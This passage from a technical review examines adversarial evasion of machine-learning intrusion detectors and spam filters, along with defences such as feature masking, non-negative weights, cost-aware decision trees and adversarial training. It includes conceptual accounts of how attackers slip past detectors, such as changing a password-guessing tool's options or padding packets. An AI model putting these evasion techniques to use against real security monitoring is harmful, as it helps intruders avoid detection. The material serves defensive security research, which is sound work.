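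More elaborate models did no better against the one-guess variant. Verkerken and colleagues tried two neural networks designed for anomaly and sequence detection, and a version of ChatGPT given labelled examples in its prompt. All three detected at least 98.9% of the original flows but none from the one-guess variant.

The results for other attacks were mixed. Variants of a port scan lowered detection from more than 99% to between 57% and 71%, depending on the classifier. Some variants closely resembled the scan in the training data, so a smaller effect is unsurprising. Variants of Slowloris, which exhausts a web server by holding connections open, evaded all five classifiers. But one of those variants was the tool with its default settings, so some of the difference may come from the tool's version or the test set-up rather than a deliberate change.

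Not every option affects the traffic. When Patator attacked a single server, changing the number of parallel tasks made no difference to the flows or the detection rates. An attacker who picks options at random could waste effort on ones that don't change the traffic.

### Imitating the change by scaling features

An experimenter who has only stored flows might try to simulate the change in Patator's option by multiplying or dividing the packet and byte counts by six, since one variant makes up to six guesses per connection and the other makes one. Verkerken and colleagues did this with the home-network flows and recalculated all the features that depend on those counts, so the records obeyed the domain constraints.

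The scaled records were supposed to imitate a real attack variant. Classifiers trained on that variant detected practically all its real flows. The support vector machine and the neural network also detected all the scaled records, but the decision tree, the random forest and gradient boosting detected none. An experimenter who relied on the scaled records would wrongly conclude that the attack evaded those three classifiers.

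Scaling fails because much of the traffic in each connection does not depend on the number of guesses. The two machines have to open the connection, exchange software versions and agree on encryption keys before the first guess. If this setup takes 15 client packets and each guess takes 2, a connection with one guess has 17 client packets and a connection with six has 27, which is 59% more rather than six times as many.

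The recorded flows follow this pattern. The paper is inconsistent about which variant lasts longer, but a connection with six guesses should contain more packets and last longer than an otherwise identical connection with one. If so, allowing several guesses increased the client's packets by about 60%, the server's packets by 155% and the duration by 416%. The duration grew most, probably because servers often pause after a wrong password. Bytes per second fell.

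A better imitation would treat the opening exchange and the guesses separately. But doing that accurately requires knowing how the tool, the server and the network behave, and the surest way to find out is to run the attack. Verkerken and colleagues argue that once an experimenter has recorded the real traffic, they have no reason to imitate it.

Editing captured packets would not be much easier. To turn six connections into one, an experimenter would have to delete five opening exchanges, join the guesses, and invent plausible acknowledgements and delays.

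### Whether evasion is practical

elShehaby and Matrawy argue that evasion attacks on learning-based NIDS remain impractical. Attackers do not normally know the detector's features or how it preprocesses them, and cannot see its verdicts. They also point to the obstacles described earlier, from features that are out of reach to the difficulty of finding packets that match a chosen vector.

The experiments with Patator seem to contradict this, since an attacker evaded most of the classifiers without calculating anything, but the two papers describe different attackers. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to compare them. It lists five kinds of power an attacker may have over a detector and assesses how realistic each is for someone who has already taken over a machine inside the network.

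The table applies their list to three attacks. The gradient attack represents methods that use the detector's internal details to calculate how its score changes with each feature.

| Power | How realistic | Gradient attack | Han and colleagues | Changing a tool's option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the training data | Unlikely | Not needed | Not needed, but the attacker collects similar benign traffic | Not needed |
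| Knowledge of the features | Partial knowledge is realistic | Full | Full or approximate | Not needed |
| Knowledge of the trained model | Unlikely | Full | Not needed | Not needed |
| Feedback from the detector | Difficult and usually limited | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Depth of manipulation | Changing traffic is realistic, but editing vectors is not | Feature vector | Packets | Attacker's host |

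Attackers struggle to get feedback because a NIDS sends its alerts to security staff. Apruzzese and colleagues describe three exceptions. The detector may automatically block what it flags, the attacker may gain access to its logs, or the organisation may use a commercial product that the attacker can buy and test. Even then, each test sends suspicious traffic or costs money, and a purchased copy may have different settings from the organisation's.

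In elShehaby and Matrawy's view, a realistic attacker changes real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to the training data. These limits support their doubts about gradient attacks but do not rule out evasion by simpler means. In one attack they consider realistic, Aiken and Scott-Hayward altered packets using knowledge of a few features and lowered detection from 99.9% to 70%.

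elShehaby and Matrawy themselves identify three approaches that are partly practical:

- The attacker can change packets blindly, as Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi did with random padding. Without feedback, the changes may make the attack easier to detect.
- The attacker can look for indirect signs of the detector's behaviour, such as response times. These also vary with the load on the network, and collecting them takes a long time.
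- The attacker can train a substitute classifier on similar data. The example they give assumes access to half of the target's training data, which they consider unrealistic.

This list omits Han and colleagues' attack because the review covers only work published since 2022. The attack uses a substitute classifier but does not require the target's own training data.

Retraining a detector regularly can also make attacks on it less effective. elShehaby and Matrawy trained three classifiers on the 2018 CIC-IDS data and retrained them daily. The attacker had full knowledge of the first day's classifiers and could edit feature vectors directly. Accuracy fell sharply that day. When the attacker used this outdated knowledge against the retrained classifiers on each of the next two days, all three were more than 90% accurate, although the new training data contained no adversarial examples.

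The experiment covers only three days and one kind of attack. In practice, someone also has to label each day's new traffic, and an attack the detector missed could enter the training data labeled as benign. More importantly, retraining defeats a gradient attack by moving the boundary the attacker measured, so it may not help against an attacker who changes Patator's option without measuring any boundary.

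Adding examples of a new variant to the training data helps classifiers detect it. Verkerken and colleagues retrained their classifiers on 80% of the flows from each variant, and the classifiers then detected more than 99.9% of the rest. But the defender must already know about a variant and record its traffic, and an attacker can switch to another.

Not knowing the detector's training data is still a problem for the attacker in these experiments. Verkerken and colleagues assume that the attacker expects the detector to recognise the original variant and always switches to one missing from the training data. A real attacker might switch to a variant that the detector has trained on. If the home-network detector had trained on the variant with one guess per connection, switching to it would have turned an attack that most of the classifiers missed into one that all five caught.

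The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that if detectors change constantly, simpler methods may work as well as sophisticated ones and be more reliable. Changing a tool's option is one such method. The evidence supports their claim that producing a chosen feature vector is difficult, but not their broader claim that evasion is impractical, because an attacker can use any vector that the detector labels benign.

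### Whether an unfamiliar variant is an adversarial perturbation

One could object that changing Patator's option produces a different attack that the classifier never learned to recognise, rather than an adversarial perturbation. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly wrote in 2021 that creating a completely new malware variant would be enough to evade a detector, but would "defeat the purpose of adversarial attacks", which make small changes to existing variants.

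Giovanni Apruzzese also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Verkerken and colleagues, which uses a broader definition. They argue that security researchers already accept changes that are small for the attacker but large in feature space. Changing one option takes almost no effort, even though it may change a flow's duration fivefold. It is also far from writing completely new malware, so the two papers do not flatly contradict each other.

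What the broader definition covers depends on how narrowly the goal is described. If the goal is to guess a password with Patator, changing the option is a modest variation. If the goal is only to gain access to the server, exploiting a software fault from the same machine would also count, although few people would call that a perturbation of password guessing.

Whether a change counts as a host-space perturbation also depends on the attacker's intent. Making one guess per connection counts if the attacker does it to avoid detection, but not if it is just their usual setting, even though the traffic is the same and the detector misses it in both cases.

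The Patator results mostly measure how well a classifier recognises unfamiliar attacks, which *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* tested separately from resistance to small changes. They do not disprove a classifier's resistance to small changes. This distinction matters to researchers comparing detectors, and to defenders mainly when they choose a remedy. Limiting how far an attacker can move each feature does little against a variant that is far from the training data, but recording more variants of the attack can help.

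## Detectors built on features that are costly to change

A defender can choose which features a classifier receives, and how much each affects the verdict, based on what an attacker can change. The most direct method is to drop every feature that an attacker can easily change. In 2025, elShehaby and Matrawy tested this method with their perturb-ability score, which sorts flow features into low, medium and high classes by how easily an attacker can change them.

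### Keeping only the low-scoring features

elShehaby and Matrawy trained four kinds of classifier on UNSW-NB15 and the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, first with features from all three classes and then with the low class alone. They extracted extra information from some of the low-scoring features. For example, they looked up the region of each destination address and replaced the destination port with the application it belongs to. They held back a fifth of each dataset for testing.

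The table gives the F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses attacks or raises false alarms and is 1 when it does neither.

| Classifier | UNSW-NB15, all features | UNSW-NB15, low class only | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, all features | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, low class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.956 | 0.954 | 0.9997 | 0.9998 |
| Support vector machine | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.9991 | 0.9989 |
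| Random forest | 0.961 | 0.959 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
| Convolutional network | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.9997 | 0.9996 |

Accuracy stayed above 98% throughout, so dropping the other features reduced it very little on these datasets. But on UNSW-NB15, the random forest raised about 5% more false alarms without those features, and the convolutional network about 11% more, which matters to the people who read the alerts.

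The false positive rate was also high to begin with. With low-scoring features only, the neural network caught almost every attack in UNSW-NB15, but nearly 9% of its alerts were false. The dataset has about 2.2 million benign records and 320,000 attacks, so the false positive rate was about 1.4%. At that rate, the neural network would have raised about 700 false alarms on the nearly 50,000 flows captured from Verkerken and colleagues' home network. The neural network did almost as badly with all the features.

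To test resistance to evasion, elShehaby and Matrawy used an attack by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi that pads packets with random bytes. They ran it on packet captures of malware and benign traffic from a public collection. Padding evaded the support vector machine in 22.5% of attempts over TCP and 39.4% over UDP, and the convolutional network in 38.4% of attempts over UDP. It never evaded the other two classifiers. After elShehaby and Matrawy dropped the medium- and high-scoring features, padding never evaded any of the four.

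The zeros follow almost automatically from the design. If padding changes only features that the classifier doesn't receive, the feature vector and the verdict stay the same. The test confirms that the score assigned the features padding affects to the right classes. It could not show whether the remaining features would stay fixed on a live network, because the attack edits recorded packets and the recorded server replies don't change in response.

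Some low-scoring features can change when an attacker runs the attack differently. For example, a port scanner can influence the connection state, and changing one option in Patator more than doubled the number of packets the server sent per flow. elShehaby and Matrawy did not test their reduced detectors against such changes.

They do respond to the experiment in which Sheatsley and colleagues evaded a classifier about half the time by changing five randomly chosen features. Their reply is that their own method aims to reduce the number of features the attacker can change, probably to fewer than five, rather than the number the detector uses. This is fair, but the estimate relies on their list of the features that published attacks affect, and an attacker may find other ways to change the traffic.

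### Masking features in a detector already in use

Removing features means training a new classifier. elShehaby and Matrawy also tried masking, which replaces each easily changed feature with a fixed value before the classifier receives it. If *xᵢ* is the measured value and *vᵢ* a neutral one, such as the feature's mean in the training data, the classifier receives

*xᵢ′* = *vᵢ* if feature *i* scores at or above a chosen threshold, and *xᵢ′* = *xᵢ* otherwise

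If the mean flow duration in the training data was 4 seconds, for example, the classifier would receive 4 for every flow, and an attacker would gain nothing by making a flow last longer.

When elShehaby and Matrawy masked the features during both training and use, the classifiers performed about as well as they did with all their features. Masking them only during use requires no retraining but is riskier, because the classifier may have learned to depend on the missing features. With this kind of masking, the random forest went from missing almost no attacks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to missing nearly 5%. On the malware captures, the support vector machine's detection rate fell from 99.7% to 30.6%.

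That damaged classifier still had an evasion rate of 0% against padding. elShehaby and Matrawy count an attack as successful only if it changes a correct verdict, so the 69% of malicious flows that passed without padding do not count as evasions. They later raised the classifier's F1 score on malicious traffic from 0.44 to 0.82 by adjusting its threshold and the masking values, among other changes.

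Masking also stopped two attacks that search for the best changes to a flow's features within constraints on the traffic. One estimates the effect of each change by querying the classifier, and the other calculates it from the classifier's internal details. Against an unprotected model trained on UNSW-NB15, they succeeded in 19.8% and 59.7% of 4,533 attempts, respectively. After elShehaby and Matrawy masked the high-scoring features, neither attack succeeded. The detector still worked, with its accuracy and F1 score staying above 0.99.

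### When a fixed feature describes the laboratory

The main objection to address and location features is that a classifier can score well on a laboratory dataset by learning which machines were involved in the attacks. In such datasets, a few machines usually launch all the attacks and a few others receive them. An attacker cannot change the destination address without losing the target, but a classifier that has only memorized these machines has learned nothing about attacks that would help on another network.

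elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge a warning from Arp and colleagues that a model given IP addresses may learn to recognise particular address ranges instead of general attack patterns. They reply that they never used the address as a number. They used it only to look up geographic information such as the country or region, which they regard as meaningful context for detecting intrusions.

Using regions makes memorisation less precise but does not prevent it. Suppose every attack in a dataset targets one of ten servers in one region, which also receives 5% of the benign flows. A classifier that knows only the region can catch every attack by flagging everything sent there, with a false positive rate of 5%. If all the attacks also target web servers, but only a fifth of the benign flows to that region do, combining the two features lowers the false positive rate to 1%. The classifier would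 look excellent in testing even though its rule describes only where the experimenters put their servers.

The rule would fail on most other networks. It would miss attacks on a company's servers in another region, because it does not flag traffic to that region. A company in the same region would get an alert for every visit to its web servers. When a detector protects a single site, all incoming traffic has the same destination region, so this feature cannot separate attacks from ordinary visits.

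elShehaby and Matrawy's other choices show that resistance to change is not enough to make a feature worth using. They removed the flow ID even though it scored low, because it would not help a detector on new traffic. The region needs to pass the same test, and their main results cannot show whether it does. The training and test records came from the same dataset, so a rule about the laboratory would have worked equally well on both. Nearly perfect scores from the low-scoring features alone could mean that these features reveal attacks, or that they reveal the test network.

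The experiment on malware captures gives a partial answer, because elShehaby and Matrawy left out IP addresses. Classifiers trained on the remaining low-scoring features still achieved F1 scores of at least 0.989, so high scores do not always depend on location. But other features can also carry traces of a test network, as the TTL values in the DARPA data did. In Verkerken and colleagues' experiments, which also excluded addresses, one random forest missed all flows of a familiar attack when they came from a simulator. A convincing test would be to train the reduced detector on one network and evaluate it on another.

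The objection is weaker for SNARE, the classifier of email senders, which was trained on real mail from far too many senders to succeed by memorizing a handful of machines. Its distance feature can also be calculated for any pair of mail servers, whereas a region's name reflects the history of one dataset. But SNARE's much higher false positive rate on unfamiliar addresses suggests that some of its accuracy depended on earlier data from the same senders.

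### Choosing features for accuracy and resistance together

Removing features without considering which ones remain can make a detector easier to evade. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* that a spam filter with a smaller vocabulary may be just as accurate on ordinary mail but let a spammer evade it by changing fewer words.

Suppose a filter flags messages whose weights add up to more than 2. If a spam message contains ten suspicious words with a weight of 0.4 each, its total is 4, and the spammer has to disguise five of them to get past the filter. A designer who wants a simpler filter might keep only two of the words, and training might then give each a weight of 2. The total is still 4, so the filter flags the message, but the spammer now has to disguise only one word.

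Zhang, Chan and colleagues therefore judge each set of features by two measures. *G*(*θ*) estimates how well a classifier performs on ordinary data with the feature set *θ*. *S*(*θ*) is the average number of changes that an attacker needs to disguise a malicious example. To select *m* features, the defender looks for the set that maximises

*G*(*θ*) + *λS*(*θ*)

where *λ* sets how much accuracy the defender will give up for resistance. Suppose one set gives 98% accuracy and takes two changes to evade, while another gives 96% and takes six. With *λ* = 0.01, the sets score 1.00 and 1.02, so the defender picks the second. With *λ* = 0.004, they score 0.988 and 0.984, and the defender picks the first. The two are equal at *λ* = 0.005, where each extra change the attacker has to make is worth half a percentage point of accuracy.

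The procedure either starts with no features and adds the best one at each step, or starts with all of them and removes the least useful. At each step it has to train a classifier for every candidate and simulate attacks on it, because Zhang, Chan and colleagues knew of no way to estimate resistance without simulating attacks. A designer who starts with no features and has 1,000 candidate words must train and attack 1,000 classifiers to choose the first word. This takes much more computing than scoring each feature once, but it accounts for how the classifier uses the features together.

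The basic version for words treats every change as equally difficult, so the selection favours classifiers that spread their weights over many features, even if the attacker can easily change all of them. To take control into account, the defender can add up the difficulty of the changes instead of counting them, as Lowd and Meek did. A feature set then scores best if evasion requires changing a feature that the attacker can't change. The result depends on the difficulty the defender assigns to each change as well as on the data.

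Spreading the weights does not always protect a detector. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) cite a test in which Grosse and colleagues tried to protect malware classifiers by selecting features of nearly equal importance. That did not work, and neither did selecting the most informative features. Fleshman and colleagues instead restrict which direction a feature can move the score.

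### Weights that added words cannot lower

If training forbids negative weights, good word insertion can no longer lower a message's spam score. Let *xᵢ* ≥ 0 be the features of a message, *wᵢ* ≥ 0 their weights, and *t* a positive threshold. The filter flags the message if

*w₁x₁* + … + *wₙxₙ* ≥ *t*

Adding words changes each feature by *δᵢ* ≥ 0, so the new total is the old total plus *w₁δ₁* + … + *wₙδₙ*. Every term is a product of two nonnegative numbers, so the total cannot fall. If the filter flagged the original message, it also flags every message the spammer can make by adding words to it. This holds even if the spammer knows every weight.

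A common way to train such a filter is to adjust the weights as usual and set any negative weight to zero after each step. The legitimate mail in the training data still influences the threshold, but a word typical of legitimate mail ends up with zero weight and cannot count in a message's favour.

Requiring non-negative weights can make a filter block genuine email. In the first spam example, adding "meeting" to a message with "prize" lowered its score from 1.5 to −0.3. With the weight of "meeting" set to zero, the score stays at 1.5 and the attack fails. But a genuine email about a prize-giving committee meeting now also scores 1.5 and goes to the spam folder. No choice of non-negative weights can flag the spam and pass this email, because the email contains everything that made the spam suspicious.

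Fleshman and colleagues expect accuracy on unaltered inputs to fall for most problems, and they advise defenders to weigh the loss in each case. They consider a small loss acceptable for malware, because an unprotected classifier may detect almost nothing once attackers adapt. The trade-off is worse for email, because losing legitimate messages is so harmful.

In experiments by Fleshman and colleagues, attackers with full knowledge of the classifiers could add material but not alter what was already there. Non-negative weights reduced successful evasion to almost 0% for malware and 0% for spam. For comparison, they cite Secure-SVM, an Android malware detector designed to resist evasion, whose detection rate fell from 95% to 60% when attackers could only add features. The two results come from different data, so the gap does not measure one method's advantage over the other.

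The method can also be used in a neural network. Fleshman and colleagues state that it is enough for the last layer to have non-negative weights and inputs. This guarantees that increasing an input to the last layer can't lower the score, but adding a word to the message still can. Suppose an earlier layer calculates 2 × "prize" − 3 × "meeting" and replaces negative results with zero. Adding "meeting" to a message that contains "prize" once changes this output from 2 to 0, which lowers the final score even if every weight in the last layer is positive. The proof also applies to added words if no layer has negative weights, and Fleshman and colleagues did restrict every layer in practice.

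The network also has to produce a single score for spam. Many networks instead calculate a score for each class and compare them, so a spammer can raise the score for legitimate mail without lowering the score for spam. Fleshman and colleagues cite a proof that a network of this kind with non-negative weights is equivalent to one with unrestricted weights, so restricting the weights gives no reason to expect protection.

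Spammers can still remove or disguise suspicious words. In the example, disguising "prize" lets the message pass with a score of −0.5. Spammers can also write a completely new message, a case Fleshman and colleagues do not study. They argue that blocking additions is still valuable because it forces attackers to use methods that take more effort. This is convincing for malware, since removing code can break the program, but less so for spam, since a spammer can often replace a word in seconds and readers may hardly notice.

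The proof also requires that adding material never lowers a feature. A bag of words meets this condition, but a filter that measures each word's share of the message does not. If "prize" makes up 2 of 100 words, adding 100 other words lowers its share from 2% to 1%. Many flow features have the same weakness. Pauses lower a flow's packet rate, for example, so an attacker could still use them to evade a detector that treats high rates as suspicious. Non-negative weights can protect a NIDS against added packets and pauses only if it uses features that these additions cannot reduce, such as total bytes and duration.

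### Building costs into decision trees

Allowing a feature to affect the score in only one direction is a crude rule, because many features can be changed, but only with some effort or expense. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) let the defender assign separate costs to increasing and decreasing each feature. For a spammer, buying a new domain name is cheaper than renting a new server. A malware author can easily remove a digital signature from a program but can't easily add a valid one from Microsoft.

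The defender can rate the cost of increasing and of decreasing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. The defender then converts each rating into a range, which is wide for low ratings and narrow for high ones. Together the ranges form a box around each training example, containing all the feature vectors that a limited attacker is assumed to be able to reach from it. The box can be asymmetrical, because a feature that is easy to increase but hard to decrease has a longer range upwards than downwards.

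Chen and colleagues use these boxes while building decision trees. An ordinary training algorithm tries many pairs of features and thresholds at each branch of a tree and keeps the pair that best separates the classes. Their version also finds the examples that could cross the threshold without leaving their boxes, and places each one on whichever side makes the separation worse. It then keeps the pair that best separates the classes after these placements.

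Suppose the algorithm has to separate ten spam links from ten legitimate ones. Splitting them by a feature that is easy to change, such as the length of the link, classifies all 20 correctly, but spammers could alter six of the spam links enough to pass as legitimate, leaving 14 correct in the worst case. Splitting them by a feature that is hard to change, such as the number of servers behind the link, classifies only 18 correctly, but spammers could alter just one of the correctly classified spam links enough to pass, leaving 17. Ordinary training chooses link length because it classifies more links correctly before any are altered, while training that accounts for evasion chooses the number of servers because it classifies more correctly in the worst case. The actual algorithm uses standard measures of separation instead of counting correct verdicts, but it chooses between features in the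 same way.

Unlike a rule that deletes every feature that is easy to change, the method lets a tree use such a feature where most spam lies so far from the threshold that a small change would not move it across. However, the method applies only to models made of decision trees, whereas a defender can drop features from any model.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on malicious links that spammers posted on Twitter. The features reflected how these spammers reused hosting infrastructure, sent visitors through long chains of redirects in different parts of the world, and switched between many links. As with sender addresses in email, a spammer can change the hosting features only by finding other machines. The researchers specified four families of cost constraints and trained 19 models with them.

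Their best model was 10.6 times as costly to evade as one trained in the ordinary way. They measured this by giving the attacker full knowledge of the model and using an exact search to find the evasive feature vector with the lowest total cost. Because the search was exact, the result is stronger evidence than the failure of an approximate attack, which might have missed a lower-cost evasion.

However, the 10.6 is based on the defender's numerical ratings of cost. It does not mean that the model catches 10.6 times as much spam or that spammers must spend 10.6 times as much. If spammers already control hundreds of servers, a change rated as expensive may cost them almost nothing. The search also works on feature vectors, so it may include combinations of values that no real chain of redirects would produce. And the 10.6 comes from the best of 19 models, so it is not a typical result.

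Widening the ranges in the boxes, which assumes a stronger attacker, generally lowered accuracy and raised the false positive rate, but did not necessarily make the model harder to evade. The defender therefore has to try several sets of costs and compare the resulting models. Chen and colleagues achieved higher accuracy, fewer false positives and a higher cost of evasion than a rival training method that assumes the same cost for every feature and direction. Knowing which features are hard to change thus had some value beyond making the model generally cautious.

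### Training on examples that no attacker could send

In adversarial training, a defender adds altered attacks, correctly labelled, to the training data so that the classifier learns to recognise them. This is an alternative to restricting features or weights. Realistic altered attacks take much longer to generate than unrealistic ones made by editing feature vectors. In 2022, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether the unrealistic ones are good enough for training, using text, botnet traffic and malware.

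Researchers compared two ways of altering training examples of botnet traffic. All the examples made with FENCE, which keeps the features consistent with one another, satisfied the constraints on network traffic, while none did when the features were changed freely. The researchers then used FENCE to attack neural networks trained with each kind of altered example, and networks trained without any.

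In each cell below, the first figure is the share of altered botnet examples that the classifier still detected. The second is the percentage chance that, on unaltered traffic, the classifier scores a random botnet example higher than a random normal one (guessing would give 50).

| Botnet | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on FENCE examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% / 97.5 | 100% / 97.3 | 100% / 96.6 |
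| Rbot | 84.9% / 63.5 | 100% / 63.5 | 100% / 59.6 |
| Virut | 70.8% / 80.0 | 100% / 78.8 | 100% / 71.9 |

The unrealistic examples protected the classifiers as well as the realistic ones did and harmed ordinary performance less. Elsewhere the paper gives a success rate of 99.7% instead of 100%, which does not affect this conclusion. The figures omit the false positive rate at the threshold the classifiers used, and a classifier that labelled everything as botnet traffic would also detect 100% of the altered attacks. This omission matters particularly for Rbot, where the classifier was not much better than guessing on unaltered traffic.

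Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the two methods moved the botnet examples in similar directions. The unrestricted method changed every feature it could, most of them slightly, while FENCE concentrated its changes on a few. But both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. Training the classifier to resist impossible changes to this feature also made it resist possible ones. Adversarial training therefore kept the feature in use, though a defender who dropped every easily changed feature would probably have lost it.

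FENCE edits feature vectors and does not generate packets, although Dyrmishi and colleagues call it realistic. The experiment therefore shows that one feature-space attack can prepare a classifier for another that satisfies more constraints, but not that the classifier would recognise botnet traffic from an attacker who used different software or settings.

The benefit was smaller for text. The unrealistic examples contained misspellings such as "pKorly" for "poorly", while the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms. On film reviews, an ordinary classifier labelled 5.5% of the synonym attacks correctly. Training on misspelled reviews raised this to 9.3%, and training on synonym attacks to 17.7%. On offensive tweets, the figures were 11.6%, 19.2% and 43.2%. The results suggest that a spam filter trained on random misspellings would remain vulnerable to a spammer who chooses words carefully,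 although the experiments did not test spam filters.

For malware, unrealistic examples gave practically no protection. The ordinary classifier detected 76.3% of working malware files that an attack program had modified. Training on freely edited feature vectors raised the detection rate only to 76.8%, and training on vectors edited within constraints lowered it slightly. Training on modified files raised the rate to 95.2%. Using four times as many unrealistic examples made no noticeable difference for malware, and training longer to produce four times as many did not close the gap for text. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples are worth trying, but a defender who gets no improvement from a small number should not expect one from a large number.

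elShehaby and Matrawy compared adversarial training with masking on UNSW-NB15. Training on examples from the two constrained attacks they had tested lowered the attacks' success rates from 19.8% to 0.8% and from 59.7% to 3.9%. Masking reduced both to zero without the 40 minutes or more that it took to generate each set of training examples. They also argue that adversarial training mainly protects against the kinds of attack used in training. The text experiments suggest that the protection can extend further. Classifiers trained on one synonym attack also became more resistant to another, with the share of correct verdicts on film reviews rising from 12.2% to 27.5%.
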